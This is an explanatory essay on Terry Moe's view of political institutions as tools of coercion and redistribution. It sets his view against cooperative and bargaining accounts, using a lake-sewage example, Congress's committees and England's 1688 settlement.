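# Terry Moe on political institutions as weapons of coercion

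## The question: whom do political institutions serve?

Political institutions are the rules by which a society governs itself and the organisations those rules set up, such as regulatory agencies. Suppose ten towns around a lake all pour untreated sewage into it. Their regional legislature, in which each town has one vote, votes eight to two to create an agency with the power to make every town build a treatment plant. The two towns that voted against the agency must build plants too. Many political scientists see such an agency as an agreement that leaves the people who live under it better off. Terry Moe, an American political scientist, answers that the eight towns have made an agreement among themselves and imposed it on the other two.

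Scholars use the word "institution" in a narrow and a broad sense. In *Institutions*, the economic historian Douglass North (1991) uses the narrow sense, defining institutions as "humanly devised constraints" on how people deal with one another, including constitutions, laws and property rights but also customs and taboos. On that definition, the law behind the lake agency is an institution, but the agency itself is an organisation. North explicitly classes regulatory agencies as organisations, along with firms and political parties, in *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance* (1992). Hodgson (2006), in *What Are Institutions*, uses the broad sense, which counts organisations as institutions too. Moe writes mostly about agencies, so the broad sense suits this dispute better. In that sense, an institution is a set of rules, or an organisation built on rules, that governs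 how people deal with one another.

The lake agency differs from a club because it rests on public authority, the legal right to make decisions that bind everyone in a territory, backed by police power. A chess player who dislikes the club's rules can resign, but the residents of the two towns can escape the law only by moving away. Moe builds his case on this difference in *Power and Political Institutions* (2005). He argues that whoever wins under democratic rules may decide for everyone, and the losers have to accept the decision.

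The eight towns wanted an agency because they faced a collective action problem, in which each party's self-interested choice leaves all of them worse off than cooperation would. Suppose a plant costs a town 3 million a year, and each plant makes the lake cleaner by an amount worth 1 million a year to each of the eight towns, whose residents swim, fish and drink there. The other two towns take their water from the hills and gain nothing from a clean lake. If one of the eight builds a plant, it pays 3 million for 1 million of benefit to itself, so it does better by not building, whatever its neighbours do. The same is true for all eight, so nobody builds. Yet if all eight built, each would get 8 million of benefit for its 3 million and come out 5 million ahead. Shepsle (2005), in *Rational Choice Institutionalism*, adds that the temptation to hold back grows because everyone can see that everyone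 else is tempted too.

The eight could try to settle the matter by contract, without a legislature. They would have to find out how much sewage each town discharges, negotiate who pays for what, inspect the plants and take defaulters to court. Economists call the costs of finding, negotiating and enforcing an agreement transaction costs. These costs are large in any complex economy. Lawyers, bankers, accountants and clerks spend most of their working time on them, and North estimates that the transaction costs that pass through markets rose from 25 per cent of American gross national product in 1870 to 45 per cent in 1970.

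Even with a finished contract, the towns have reason to distrust one another. Any of the eight that breaks its promise to build saves 3 million and loses only the 1 million of benefit from its own plant, and the others know this. They need a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because breaking it would be impossible or against the promiser's interest. An agency that fines defaulters 4 million a year would make the towns' promises credible. Governments have the same difficulty with their own promises. In North's example, a market for long-term lending will not grow under a ruler who can seize property at will, unless the ruler shows restraint or accepts limits on royal power.

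The agency makes the two towns that voted against it worse off. With ten plants in operation, each of the other eight towns pays 3 million and gets 10 million of benefit, a net gain of 7 million. Each of the two pays 3 million and gets nothing. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A private pact among the eight would have been a Pareto improvement, since it would have given each of them 5 million and cost the other two nothing. The agency is not, although the region as a whole gains more from the agency (50 million a year) than from the pact (40 million).

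The eight towns could fix this by compensating the other two. A total payment of 6 to 16 million a year would leave no town worse off than under the pact, and any amount strictly between those limits would make all ten better off. But eight of the ten votes were enough to pass the law without paying anyone.

These comparisons depend on the baseline. For the two dissenting towns, the natural baseline is the status quo before the institution was created, with a dirty lake, no plants and no fines. Once the law is in force, a dissenting town can spend 3 million on a plant or 4 million on the fine, so it will build the plant. An observer who saw only this choice might conclude that the town had chosen to take part and was better off for doing so. Both conclusions are true given those two options, but the town is still 3 million a year worse off than it was before the vote, and it cannot choose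 to go back.

The example follows rational-choice theorists in treating each town as a single party that calculates. They assume that people have goals, can rank the possible outcomes, and pick the action they expect to serve their goals best, given what they expect others to do. Shepsle describes the method as writing out a script. The theorist lists the actors, the moves open to each, the order in which they move, what they know when they move, and the outcome each combination of moves produces. Adding the actors' preferences turns the script into a game that the theorist can solve. Politicians in these models usually want to stay in office, to get the policies they favour, or both. A legislator who loves the lake for its own sake fits the assumptions as well as one who owns a hotel on the shore, because the assumptions don't require anyone to be greedy.

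Theorists can also treat the rules as something the players settle for themselves, which Shepsle illustrates with childhood ball games. The children adapted the official rules of baseball to their own field, and the rules held as long as nearly everyone was willing to play by them. But the child who had brought the bat and ball could insist on a change and usually get it. Moe, his opponents and the political scientist Jack Knight disagree, roughly, about whether that child's advantage is a detail or central. They share the same assumptions. Moe and Knight both reason as rational-choice theorists, but they object to how their colleagues have applied the method.

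### Moe, Knight and the order of the texts

Moe is an emeritus professor at Stanford and a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, a research institute there. His Stanford profile lists his main interests as the presidency, American political institutions and the politics of education. He knew the theory he was attacking well. In 1984 he had published "The New Economics of Organization", an early article in political science on the economic theories of the firm from which the cooperative account grew.

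According to Moe, those theories changed the direction of the field. Earlier rational-choice scholars had written a good deal about power. Some studied agenda control, the power to decide which options other people can choose from, and showed how a school board or a government bureau could use it to get its way. Others studied lobbying and the waste caused by special-interest policies. Economists, meanwhile, had developed theories of why firms exist and how owners get useful work out of employees they cannot fully observe. In the 1980s political scientists borrowed these tools, along with the habit of asking how an institution helps people cooperate.

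Moe first replied in "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure", published in 1989 in the Brookings Institution volume *Can the Government Govern?* Two more essays followed in 1990. "The Politics of Structural Choice" set out a theory of public bureaucracy, and "Political Institutions: The Neglected Side of the Story" challenged the theorists directly. In the latter, Moe wrote that political institutions "are also weapons of coercion and redistribution", as quoted in Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' reading notes. As the word "also" indicates, he did not deny that institutions help people to cooperate. Fifteen years after the essay appeared, Moe recalled that he "didn't get a standing ovation" when he presented the argument at a conference of rational-choice theorists at Yale.

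Jack Knight, now a professor of law and political science at Duke University, published *Institutions and Social Conflict* in 1992. He trained first as a lawyer and, according to his curriculum vitae at the Russell Sage Foundation, spent two years as a legal-aid attorney in Virginia before receiving a doctorate from the University of Chicago in 1989. When the book appeared, he was teaching at Washington University in St. Louis, where North also taught. The two later wrote together, so the camps in this debate were never entirely separate. Knight's subject is broader than Moe's. In the book's *Introduction*, Knight (1992) starts from the informal conventions that govern families and neighbourhoods and treats them as the base on which formal institutions stand.

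Moe returned to the subject in 2005 with *Power and Political Institutions*. By then, writers on institutions mentioned power so often that Moe suspected most scholars thought it was already part of the theory. He thought they were mistaken, because those writers still based their explanations on voluntary agreement. The article restates the 1990 argument in response to this problem and also assesses Knight.

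### Three positions and what divides them

The cooperative account holds that institutions exist because they solve collective action problems and benefit those who take part. North, Shepsle and the political scientist Barry Weingast all contributed to it, though North in particular knew that rulers often build institutions that impoverish their subjects.

Moe argues that the winners of a political contest cooperate with one another to use public authority over everyone else. Because they may later lose that authority, he argues, they design institutions to protect what they have won.

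Knight argues that institutions are a by-product of conflict over who gets what, and that the parties with more bargaining power get the rules that favour them. In the chapter *The Spontaneous Emergence of Social Institutions*, he grants that rival theorists often acknowledge such conflicts. But he objects that they then concentrate on what makes the pursuit of private advantage benefit everyone, and leave the content of the rules largely unexplained.

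In the lake example, all three positions can explain why the eight towns wanted an agency. A follower of the cooperative account will look first at the 5 million that each of the eight could gain by acting together, while Moe will look first at the 3 million that each of the other two loses. Knight's theory applies most directly to the range between 6 and 16 million, where every town can gain but the towns still have much to fight over.

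One question between them is whether institutions impose losses or only divide gains. The use of force does not settle it, because the cooperative account also allows for coercion. Shepsle observes that in a collective action problem everyone would be better off with some means of compelling contributions, and the eight towns might gladly vote for fines on themselves. The answer depends on whether the people being coerced end up better or worse off than under the original status quo. Moe says that they often end up worse off. Moe and Knight's own emphasis on conflict suggest different answers to whether Knight's theory can describe that outcome or only an unequal sharing of benefits.

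Another question is how winners behave when they expect that they may one day lose. In a few years the two hill towns may find allies and win control of the legislature at an election. The eight could respond in two ways to this political uncertainty, which means not knowing who will hold public authority in future. They might insulate the agency, designing it so that later holders of public authority cannot easily change or control it. Or they might bring the hill towns into its management on decent terms, hoping for decent treatment when they are outvoted themselves. Moe expects them to insulate it. This matters because a society in which winners share their gains will have quite different institutions from one in which they protect them from future opponents.

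Fortifying an agency may not work, since a legislature that can create an agency by law can also abolish it by law or cut its budget. If a new majority can undo the old one's work within a few years, the losers' position is much less bleak than Moe's account suggests, and the winners had little reason to design the agency so carefully. But if the agency outlives the coalition that made it, people who had no vote in the matter may be building treatment plants long after residents of the eight towns have forgotten why they wanted them.

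## Institutions as agreements that benefit those who make them

The cooperative account starts from a deal that both sides want but cannot make. Moe, who explains the theory before attacking it, gives the example of an employer who needs an expert. Suppose the director of the lake agency wants to hire an engineer. A diligent engineer would do work worth 100,000 a year and accept 80,000 or more. A careless one would do work worth 40,000 and accept 35,000. The director and the diligent engineer could share a gain of 20,000, but the director can't tell the applicants apart. If half of them are careless, a random hire is worth 70,000 on average, so the director won't offer 80,000 and the diligent engineer goes elsewhere.

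Economists call this adverse selection, and it comes from hidden information. Hidden action causes a related problem called moral hazard. Even an able engineer may loaf once hired, because the director can't watch every survey. Shepsle points out that voters face both problems. They can't be sure before an election that a candidate shares their views, and they can't see what the winner does in a secret committee meeting.

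Rules and monitoring can make the deal workable. Suppose the contract pays 30,000, plus a bonus of 55,000 if the year's work passes an inspection that costs the agency 5,000. A careless engineer would fail and earn only 30,000, less than the 35,000 available elsewhere, so only diligent engineers apply. The diligent engineer gets 85,000, and the agency is 10,000 ahead after paying for the inspection. The bonus also discourages loafing. This contract is a small institution, and it exists because both sides are better off with it.

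Power nearly disappears from this account. The director gives the orders, but the engineer accepted that authority as part of a good bargain and, as Moe notes, could just as well have designed the contract. The engineer's expertise, which also looks like a source of power, is mostly a handicap in this theory because it gives employers a reason not to pay a good engineer what the work is worth. In a survey that Moe quotes, Weingast applied the same idea to politics, writing that the essence of institutions is "to enforce mutually beneficial exchange and cooperation".

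### Deals between legislators

Weingast and Marshall (1988), in *The Industrial Organization of Congress*, applied this reasoning to the United States Congress. Almost no interest has a majority there, so a member from a farming district needs votes from colleagues whose constituents have no farms. Members can trade votes, but such trades are hard to enforce. In their example, one group of members wants dams and bridges, and another wants a regulatory agency that will serve its constituents for years. Each votes for the other's bill. Once the dams and bridges are built, the first group needs nothing more from the second and can join other members to end the agency's benefits. The second group can foresee this and may refuse the trade.

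A promise to vote for a colleague's bill later in the session is no safer. The member who made the promise can claim that voters back home have changed their minds, and nobody else can check. The bill may also change before the vote. For example, its drafters may rewrite it to take more for themselves once they have been promised enough votes. Members can avoid the problem by putting everything into a single bill, as they do with local building projects, but many bills can't be voted on together.

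Reputation helps agreements hold, because people who will need favours next year have a reason to keep their promises this year. Shepsle counts this kind of repeated dealing among the main remedies for collective action problems. Weingast and Marshall agree, but they argue that reputation fails when legislators have private information and can't foresee everything that might happen. About a tenth of legislators also change each term. Weingast and Marshall argue that legislators design rules for situations where reputation fails, and that the rules and reputations then support each other.

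In Congress, the rules of the committee system serve this purpose. In their simplified model, each committee has its own policy area, and only that committee can bring bills in the area to a vote. Members keep their committee seats for as long as they win re-election and want to stay, and they can't sell them. When a seat falls vacant, members bid for it by giving up their chance of a seat on another committee, so members from farming districts tend to end up on the agriculture committee. If the dam builders try to cancel the agency's benefits, the committee in charge of the agency won't let their bill come to a vote, even if most of the chamber supports them. This control over the agenda protects the benefits in a way that a promise could not.

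The model explains why a legislature would let a few members with a special interest defy the majority, which otherwise looks perverse. It assumes that parties place no constraints on their members. Weingast and Marshall don't dwell on how the committee's veto affects people who never joined the agreement. They imagine the dam builders joining forces with the minority left out of the original trade. The veto stops that minority as firmly as it stops the dam builders, even though the minority never promised anything. Moe calls the people who made an agreement insiders and those who must obey it without having agreed outsiders. The veto that holds insiders to their promises to one another also holds outsiders to a bargain they opposed.

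### Keeping an agency to the bargain

Legislators who pass a law depend on officials to carry it out. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, treat this as another case of the employer's problem. The employer is the enacting coalition, meaning the legislators and interest groups whose agreement creates an institution, and the employee is the agency. Legislators can investigate the agency themselves, which takes a lot of time, or wait for a "fire alarm", a complaint from the people the law was meant to help.

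But catching a disobedient agency is easier than correcting it. Suppose the House of Representatives wants to cut a pollutant by 20 per cent, the Senate by 30 and the president by 50, and they settle on 35. Each can veto a new law, and each prefers whatever is closest to its own target. If the agency's officials then impose a cut of 45 per cent, the president will prefer that to 35 and block any attempt to go back. If they impose 25, the House will block it. Even if they impose 60, which is too much for all three, the original deal would not be restored, because the president would accept nothing below 40.

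McCubbins and colleagues think something similar happened to the Clean Air Act of 1970. Courts ruled that regulators must stop air quality from deteriorating in places where it was still good, and politicians could no longer recover the bargain they had struck. But they could still change how the Environmental Protection Agency made its decisions, and Congress rewrote those procedures in 1977.

The coalition does better to constrain the agency in advance. Under the most demanding American procedures, officials must announce that they are considering a new rule, invite comments, hold a hearing with cross-examination and publish the evidence for their decision. McCubbins and colleagues argue that this process is slow partly by design, because delay gives the coalition time to step in before the agency creates a new status quo. Procedures also favour particular groups. The maker of a drug has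 to prove that it is safe before selling it, whereas a chemical stays on the market unless someone proves it dangerous, so doubt about safety hurts drug companies and helps chemical companies. By choosing such rules, a coalition can "stack the deck" for its supporters without knowing what decisions the agency will face.

Balla (1998) found evidence against this idea in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, which examined a reform of the fees that Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, pays to doctors. When the agency in charge invited comments, it responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to those the reform was supposed to benefit. This is a single case, and Congress may have influenced the agency in other ways, but it suggests that a comment procedure doesn't reliably deliver what its designers wanted.

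Horn (1995), in *The Political Economy of Public Administration*, looks at the coalition's other problem, making its promises last. Legislators often gain electoral support from a law quickly, while the groups that support them wait years for the benefits. Groups that expect a later legislature to take those benefits away will offer less support, so legislators gain by protecting the agency from their successors. The best choice between, say, a government department and a state-owned company depends on both this protection and the cost of keeping officials faithful. Johnson, in *Murray Horn Revisited*, finds that this describes government in New Zealand pretty well, but works less well for aid programmes in developing countries, where corruption and weak administration often defeated the original purpose.

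Moe complains that these writers pay no attention to the losers. That is slightly unfair to McCubbins and colleagues, who write that policies involving conflict "necessarily will produce winners and losers". But they use the point only to explain why a coalition would bias an agency's procedures, and then return to the coalition's difficulties. Their theory explains very well how the eight lake towns could trust one another and their agency, but it explains little about the two hill towns, whose losses last longer when the lake towns' promises are more durable.

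### England after 1688

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast 1989) makes the most famous historical case for the cooperative account. The Stuart kings, who came to the English throne in 1603, were always short of money. In 1617 the Crown took in £450,000 and spent £486,000. To cover such gaps the kings sold land, titles and monopolies, and they forced wealthy subjects to lend. That year James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest, then forced the lenders to renew the loan repeatedly. They waited until 1628 for their money. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safekeeping.

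The kings had a good reason to repay their loans, since a borrower who repays can borrow again. North and Weingast argue that war repeatedly overrode this motive, because a king who may lose his throne this year doesn't worry much about his credit in ten years. The law didn't restrain him either, since he could dismiss judges who ruled against him, and the Star Chamber, a royal court, could reverse their judgments. Lenders knew that nobody could make him pay, so he could not borrow on terms he was willing to accept.

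Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641 and then won a civil war, but the republic that followed failed, and the Stuarts returned in 1660 and resumed their old practices. In 1672 the Crown partly repudiated a debt of more than £1 million. In the 1680s it rewrote the charters of many towns to keep its opponents, the Whigs, out of Parliament, and only one of the 104 members those towns elected was a Whig. James II then turned on his own supporters as well. They joined the opposition in 1688, and Parliament gave the throne to William and Mary.

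Under the new settlement, the Crown could no longer raise taxes without Parliament, set up its own courts or dismiss judges at will. Parliament soon won the right to audit royal spending too. North and Weingast explain why both sides stuck to these terms. The king knew that Parliament might remove him, since Charles I and James II had both lost the throne. Parliament also now voted William enough taxes to fight a major war against France, which he badly wanted. Parliament could not easily plunder people as the Stuarts had done, because it could spend money only on purposes that the Crown proposed, and independent courts protected property.

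Lenders now had representatives who could block a default. Parliament set aside a particular tax to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. In 1694 the subscribers to one large loan formed the Bank of England, which needed Parliament's consent to lend to the Crown. They had expected to raise the money slowly, if at all, and raised all of it within a fortnight. North and Weingast give these figures for government borrowing:

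| Date | Government debt | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | about £1 million | 6 to 30%, on short-term loans only |
| 1693–95 | £8.4 million (1695) | 14% (1693) |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720–21 | £54.0 million (1720) | 5% (1721) |
| 1730–31 | £51.4 million (1730) | 3% (1731) |

Prices in 1720 were only about 3 per cent higher than in 1688, so inflation doesn't explain the growth in debt. Lenders were supplying fifty times as much money at a much lower rate, which is hard to explain unless they had come to trust the borrower. Private finance grew as well. Trade in short-dated securities rose from about £300,000 a year in the early 1690s to £11 million in the early 1710s.

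The timing fits North and Weingast's argument less well than the totals do. Five years after the revolution the government was still paying 14 per cent interest, so a new king and a new constitution were evidently not enough to reassure lenders. North and Weingast say that confidence grew with experience. They also admit that nobody can know what would have happened if the Stuarts, who had borrowed substantial sums before 1672, had stayed in power.

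Moe objects to the lesson that readers usually take from this history, that king and lenders solved a shared problem by limiting the king's power. The kings resisted those limits fiercely, and it took violence and revolution to impose them. North and Weingast acknowledge this, writing that Parliament's side forced the reforms, "often violently, upon the Crown", so the dispute is only over whether a theory of mutual benefit can account for these facts.

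The theory can't explain how the settlement began, because "the king" gained only if James II, who lost a throne, and William III, who received one, count as the same party. It better explains why the settlement lasted, since William could raise sums that no Stuart had been able to raise and so had less reason to fight it. Even then, the threat of removal still helped hold the bargain together. Moe also asks about ordinary people, who were not part of the deal. Much of the money for interest came from excise and customs duties, which people without a vote also paid. They may eventually have benefited from economic growth, but they had no say in the settlement.

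### Democracy as a pact between rivals

The political scientist Adam Przeworski studied a more recent version of the problem in the transitions to democracy in Latin America and Eastern Europe. He asked why a party that has just lost an election would hand over power instead of fighting. As Moe summarises his answer, the losers expect to do better over time by competing in future elections.

Suppose, for illustration, that a term in office is worth 10 to a party, a term in opposition is worth 2, and fighting would bring an average of 4 per term after counting the damage. A party that expects to win half of all future elections would average 6 per term by accepting defeat, so it does, provided it is patient enough. If it expected to win only one election in ten, it would average 2.8 and would fight instead. In this model, democracy survives without anyone to enforce it as long as both rivals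 expect to win more than one election in four.

Moe asks who was left out. The two rivals made a pact because each was strong enough to threaten the other, and perhaps the peace of the whole country, but their agreement also binds everyone else. A third group with no army and no prospect of office may welcome the peace, or both rivals may be content to govern in ways that harm it, and we can't tell which from the calculation.

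### Constitutions as contracts and as coordination

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock took the idea of agreement furthest in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They ask why people would unanimously agree to a constitution that lets some of them outvote the others. They argue that each person must weigh the harm others can do by making decisions without that person's consent against the effort of reaching a decision. The harm falls as the required majority rises, and it disappears when everyone must agree. The effort rises with the required majority, because anyone whose vote is essential can hold out for a better offer. A sensible person wants the majority at which the harm and effort together are lowest.

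Agreement is easier when people choose rules before they know which side they will be on. Suppose the ten towns draw up their regional constitution before anyone knows which eight will depend on the lake. Each town then has an 80% chance of gaining 7 million a year from a compulsory agency and a 20% chance of losing 3 million, for an average gain of 5 million. The average gain from a voluntary pact among the lake towns is 4 million. If the towns care only about average gains, all ten will vote for a constitution that lets the majority coerce the minority.

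This is the cooperative account's best answer to the complaint that institutions create losers. It explains why people might want majority rule even though they will sometimes lose, and why they might insist on larger majorities for decisions that could ruin them. But the hill towns in the example already knew where their water came from, and Moe replies that real populations never gave the consent the argument requires.

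The political theorist Russell Hardin thought a constitution was more like the convention of driving on one side of the road than like a contract. The parties to a contract can go to court if someone breaks it, but a constitution has to create the courts. It holds, as the driving convention does, because once nearly everyone follows it, no one gains by departing from it alone.

Suppose two regions could live under either of two constitutions. The first gives the north a payoff of 10 and the south 4, the second reverses those payoffs, and if the regions follow different constitutions, each gets 1. Once the first is in force, the south would prefer the second, but switching alone would cut its payoff from 4 to 1, so it stays with the first. Hardin can thus explain how a constitution survives for generations among people who never agreed to it and may not like it.

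The same reasoning helps explain the English case. North and Weingast note that the settlement of 1689 set out the conduct that would justify removing a king. Nobody wants to rebel alone, and a public list of offences let people all over the country know when others were likely to resist too.

Hardin's approach doesn't explain why the regions ended up with the constitution that favours the north, which Knight explains by bargaining power. It also can't show that the south has benefited. The south stays because 4 is better than 1, but like the hill towns once the fines are in force, it may be worse off than it was at the start.

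## Moe's account of public authority and coercion

In his 2005 article, Moe makes his case with democracies rather than dictatorships, which don't ask for anyone's consent, because elections and constitutional rules give the cooperative account its best chance of being right. He concentrates on agencies because they make up most of a modern government, but he thinks the same argument covers taxes, benefits and public programmes.

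In his 1990 essay, Moe called political institutions "weapons of coercion and redistribution". They coerce because people must obey rules they opposed, and they redistribute because the winners choose rules that favour themselves at the losers' expense. In another passage, which Wikisum quotes, he describes a legal way to impose on people "outcomes they would never agree to voluntarily". This can happen even in an honest vote, like the one the eight lake towns won, which cost the two hill towns 3 million a year each.

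### Why winners don't need consent

Moe starts from the right of political winners to decide for everyone. People who expect to lose from a business deal can turn it down, but those who lose a vote can escape the law only by emigrating, which is rarely practical. The winners therefore don't need to offer terms the losers would accept, and they can design an agency to suit themselves.

How much the winners can impose depends on how hard it is to leave. If each hill town has 10,000 people, a treatment plant costs each resident 300 a year, and hardly anyone would sell a house and move to avoid that. If it cost each resident 30,000 a year, the towns would soon be empty. The chance to leave therefore limits people's losses but does not prevent them.

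Some people in the private economy can't easily walk away either, such as a worker with only one employer within reach or a monopoly's customer. Moe admits this, but he contrasts firms with governments to make the logic clear. He thinks economists underrate power inside firms too.

People who lose in politics would not be safe without public authority. Moe writes that where nobody makes or enforces law, people are "free to be robbed, free to be murdered, free to be enslaved". A government protects people from one another, but it also gives whoever controls it a legal means of coercion.

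### Insiders and outsiders

In a private firm, the owners, managers and workers agree on the rules that they themselves must live by, so it makes sense to judge the firm by whether they all gain.

Besides its own staff, the lake agency's insiders include the legislators who voted for it and the groups that lobbied for it, such as hotel owners on the shore. In Moe's account, legislators and interest groups agree on what the agency should do, and legislators and officials agree on the terms on which the officials will do it. He counts the officials as willing parties because they can quit or choose not to apply. Both agreements benefit everyone who makes them, and Moe thinks the cooperative account explains them well.

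But the rules these agreements produce also bind the outsiders. The agreement behind the lake agency obliges the hill towns to build plants, whereas a firm's contract with its engineer doesn't oblige the neighbours to do anything.

Moe argues that cooperation and coercion depend on each other here. No single lake town could make a hill town build a plant. It needs the votes of other towns, so the eight lake towns must first settle their own differences. The prospect of coercion, in turn, gives them a stronger reason to settle. Each lake town would earn 5 million a year from a private pact, but 7 million from an agency that also binds the two hill towns. The extra 2 million comes from being able to coerce the hill towns.

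This is why Moe asks for a balance between power and cooperation, which he calls "two sides of the same coin". A theorist needs cooperation to explain how the eight towns came to act together, and power to explain part of why they wanted to.

### Could the winners compensate the losers?

Defenders of the cooperative account can reply that bargaining will protect the losers. They draw on the Coase theorem, which grew out of the work of the economist Ronald Coase. In its common form, the theorem holds that if bargaining costs nothing, resources will go to whoever values them most, because people will make every deal from which they can all gain. In politics, the winners from a useful policy could compensate the losers and still gain, and the losers from a wasteful policy could pay its supporters to drop it.

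In a hypothetical example, one policy is worth 15 to its supporters and costs its opponents 10, while another is worth 10 to its supporters and costs its opponents 15. Bargaining costs either nothing or 6, which is more than the 5 that a deal could create or save. The outcome also depends on whether the supporters need their opponents' consent. Each cell gives the supporters' result first and the opponents' second.

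| Policy | Cost of bargaining | Supporters need consent | Supporters can act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| +15 / −10 | 0 | They pay 12 for it: +3 / +2 | Policy passes: +15 / −10 |
| +15 / −10 | 6 | No deal, no policy: 0 / 0 | Policy passes: +15 / −10 |
| +10 / −15 | 0 | No policy: 0 / 0 | Opponents pay 12 to stop it: +12 / −12 |
| +10 / −15 | 6 | No policy: 0 / 0 | Policy passes: +10 / −15 |

Only one of the eight cells fits the cooperative account. In that cell, supporters of the useful policy need their opponents' consent and can bargain at low cost, so they pay the opponents 12 and both sides gain. If bargaining costs too much, there is no deal and everyone forgoes a good policy. If the supporters can act alone, they have no reason to pay.

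Free bargaining does prevent the wasteful policy. The opponents would rather pay 12 to stop it than lose 15, and the supporters would rather take the 12 than gain 10 from the policy. But the opponents are still 12 worse off than if nobody had proposed it. Moe writes that the winners in such a deal "get a bundle for simply threatening" to use public authority.

Moe rests most of his reply on the difficulty of bargaining. Someone has to identify all the winners and losers, agree on the amounts, and make promises that will survive the next election. He argues that the cooperative account explains institutions by the size of such difficulties, so its followers can't assume them away when losers need compensation. This is a fair point, but the table suggests a stronger reply. Opponents lose in every cell where supporters can act alone, including those where nothing impedes bargaining. Easy bargaining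 can prevent waste for society, but losers are protected by the need for their consent.

Farm policy is probably an example of waste that bargaining fails to prevent. Governments often support farmers by raising crop prices, which keeps land and labour in farming that would produce more elsewhere. A direct payment could give farmers the same income at less cost to everyone else. In *Inefficient Redistribution*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) explain why farmers might still prefer high prices. A payment restricted to today's farmers would not attract newcomers, so the farm vote would shrink, and a later government could stop the payments. High prices draw new people into farming, which preserves the votes that sustain the support. The cheaper deal fails because nobody can guarantee that the payments will continue once there are few farmers.

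Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014), in *The Political Coase Theorem*, used a laboratory experiment to test how much such promises matter. As the theory predicts, groups did better overall when their members had more ways to commit, but only large improvements in the ability to commit had a significant effect. When commitment was hard, people also cooperated more than the model predicted, which mildly supports the cooperative account. However, these results concern the total gain, and a larger total can still leave some people worse off.

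Holcombe (2018), in *The Coase Theorem, Applied to Markets and Government*, uses the theorem to reach a conclusion close to Moe's. Holcombe argues that economists who say the theorem fails in politics have misread it, because it shows that high transaction costs explain why resources go to the wrong uses. Legislators, well-placed lobbyists, agency heads and business leaders can bargain easily with one another, so they make deals that suit them. Most citizens can't take part and are harmed by the deals, much as people who live near a steel mill are harmed by its smoke. Holcombe adds that the same people tend to stay inside the deals in politics, whereas people in markets are sometimes inside a deal and sometimes outside it.

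The hill towns don't quite fit this explanation. They had seats in the legislature and could have bargained with the other eight as easily as anyone. They lost because the eight didn't need their votes. Holcombe's theory explains why unorganised citizens lose, and Moe's also covers organised opponents who turn up, argue their case and are outvoted.

### Did the losers agree to the system?

Another defence is that those who lose from particular agencies still gain from the system as a whole. The hill towns lose on sewage, but they may win on roads, and they would do worse with no constitution. Firms make similar long-term contracts. They know that some decisions will go against them, but they agree on a procedure for settling disputes because they expect to gain overall. The economist Oliver Williamson calls such an arrangement a governance structure.

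Moe replies that firms sign these contracts and can leave them. Citizens are mostly born into a political system, never agree to it, and can leave it only by leaving the country. Buchanan and Tullock's argument that people would agree to rules before knowing which side they would be on may help justify a constitution, but it doesn't explain how one arose, because nobody actually made that agreement.

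Moe also objects that this defence explains a different institution. A theory of institutions should account for the lake agency, with its powers and fines, but contract theorists discuss majority rule instead. Even if majority rule benefits everyone, it could have produced this agency, a weaker one or none, so its merits don't explain why the hill towns got this one.

Buchanan thought majority rule involved some coercion. *The Essential James Buchanan* (Fraser Institute, 2023) explains that, in his view, only unanimity would make politics fully comparable to market exchange. Under any weaker rule, some people can impose burdens on others who have not consented. He and Moe could therefore agree about what happened to the hill towns but disagree about whether an earlier choice of rules makes it part of a larger agreement.

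But if unanimity were required, one hill town could block the agency, and the lake towns would have to go on living with that town's sewage, which they never consented to either. In the example, each hill town's sewage costs the lake towns a total of 8 million a year, while the plant that would stop it costs 3 million. In *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, the political theorist Rae argues that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible, because people can't escape being vulnerable to the authority of others. If Rae is right, Moe's finding that an institution binds people against their will is not enough by itself to condemn it.

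### "Your money or your life"

Moe's clearest example of coercion is a robbery, which involves no government. A robber says "your money or your life", and the victim hands over the money. Most people would say that the robber forced the victim to pay, although an economist could call this a voluntary exchange because the victim compared two options and chose the better one.

Moe resolves the disagreement by asking which options the victim had. Before the robber arrived, the victim could keep both the money and the life. The robber took that option away and left two worse ones. Paying leaves the victim better off than dying would, but 200 worse off than under the original status quo. Both comparisons hold because they use different alternatives. The second measures the loss, whatever the exchange is called.

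A shopkeeper who offers a coat for 200, by contrast, gives the customer a new option, and the customer can still keep the money. An institution that winners impose works more like the robbery, because it takes an option away. The hill towns had to choose between a plant and a fine, and could no longer have neither. The opponents in the table who pay 12 to stop a wasteful policy are in the same position, although the only threat they face is a vote.

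The robber exercises agenda control by removing the original status quo. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber applies the same idea to countries that join international organisations they never wanted. A person can also control the agenda by leaving the status quo in place and keeping better alternatives from being considered. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that elites often keep their position this way, stopping awkward proposals from coming up so that they never have to defeat them.

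A school budget shows how useful control of the agenda can be. Suppose voters want to spend 100 and like other budgets less the further they are from 100. If they reject the school board's proposal, the budget falls to 40. A board that wants to spend as much as possible can propose 155, and voters will accept because 155 is 55 away from their preferred figure, while 40 is 60 away. They would much rather have 100, but the board never offers it. Congressional committees can protect an agency in the same way, by keeping proposals to abolish it off the agenda.

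Moe leaves open whether a rich country exercises power when it pays a poor one to accept troops on its soil. The payment gives the poor country another option, and both governments gain. But the rich country gets what it wants, and the troops may limit what neighbouring countries can do. Moe advises theorists to begin with the clearer cases of coercion and force, where someone is plainly worse off.

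Moe's measure also needs care when the original status quo was unjust. The abolition of slavery left slaveholders worse off than before, so by this measure they were its victims. Critics similarly object that Buchanan's emphasis on unanimity protects existing inequality, and Meadowcroft (2014) aims to answer them in *Exchange, unanimity and consent*. We can use Moe's comparison to find who lost and how much, but not whether they had a right to what they lost. The same caution applies to towns that had been free to pour sewage into a shared lake.

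### Does coercion need a new theory?

In notes on Wikisum, a student raises an objection to the robber example. If handing over the money still counts as voluntary choice, theorists can model it with the tools they have, and the student asks why they should change anything. The student can't see what Moe wants from theorists beyond an admission that the losers do badly.

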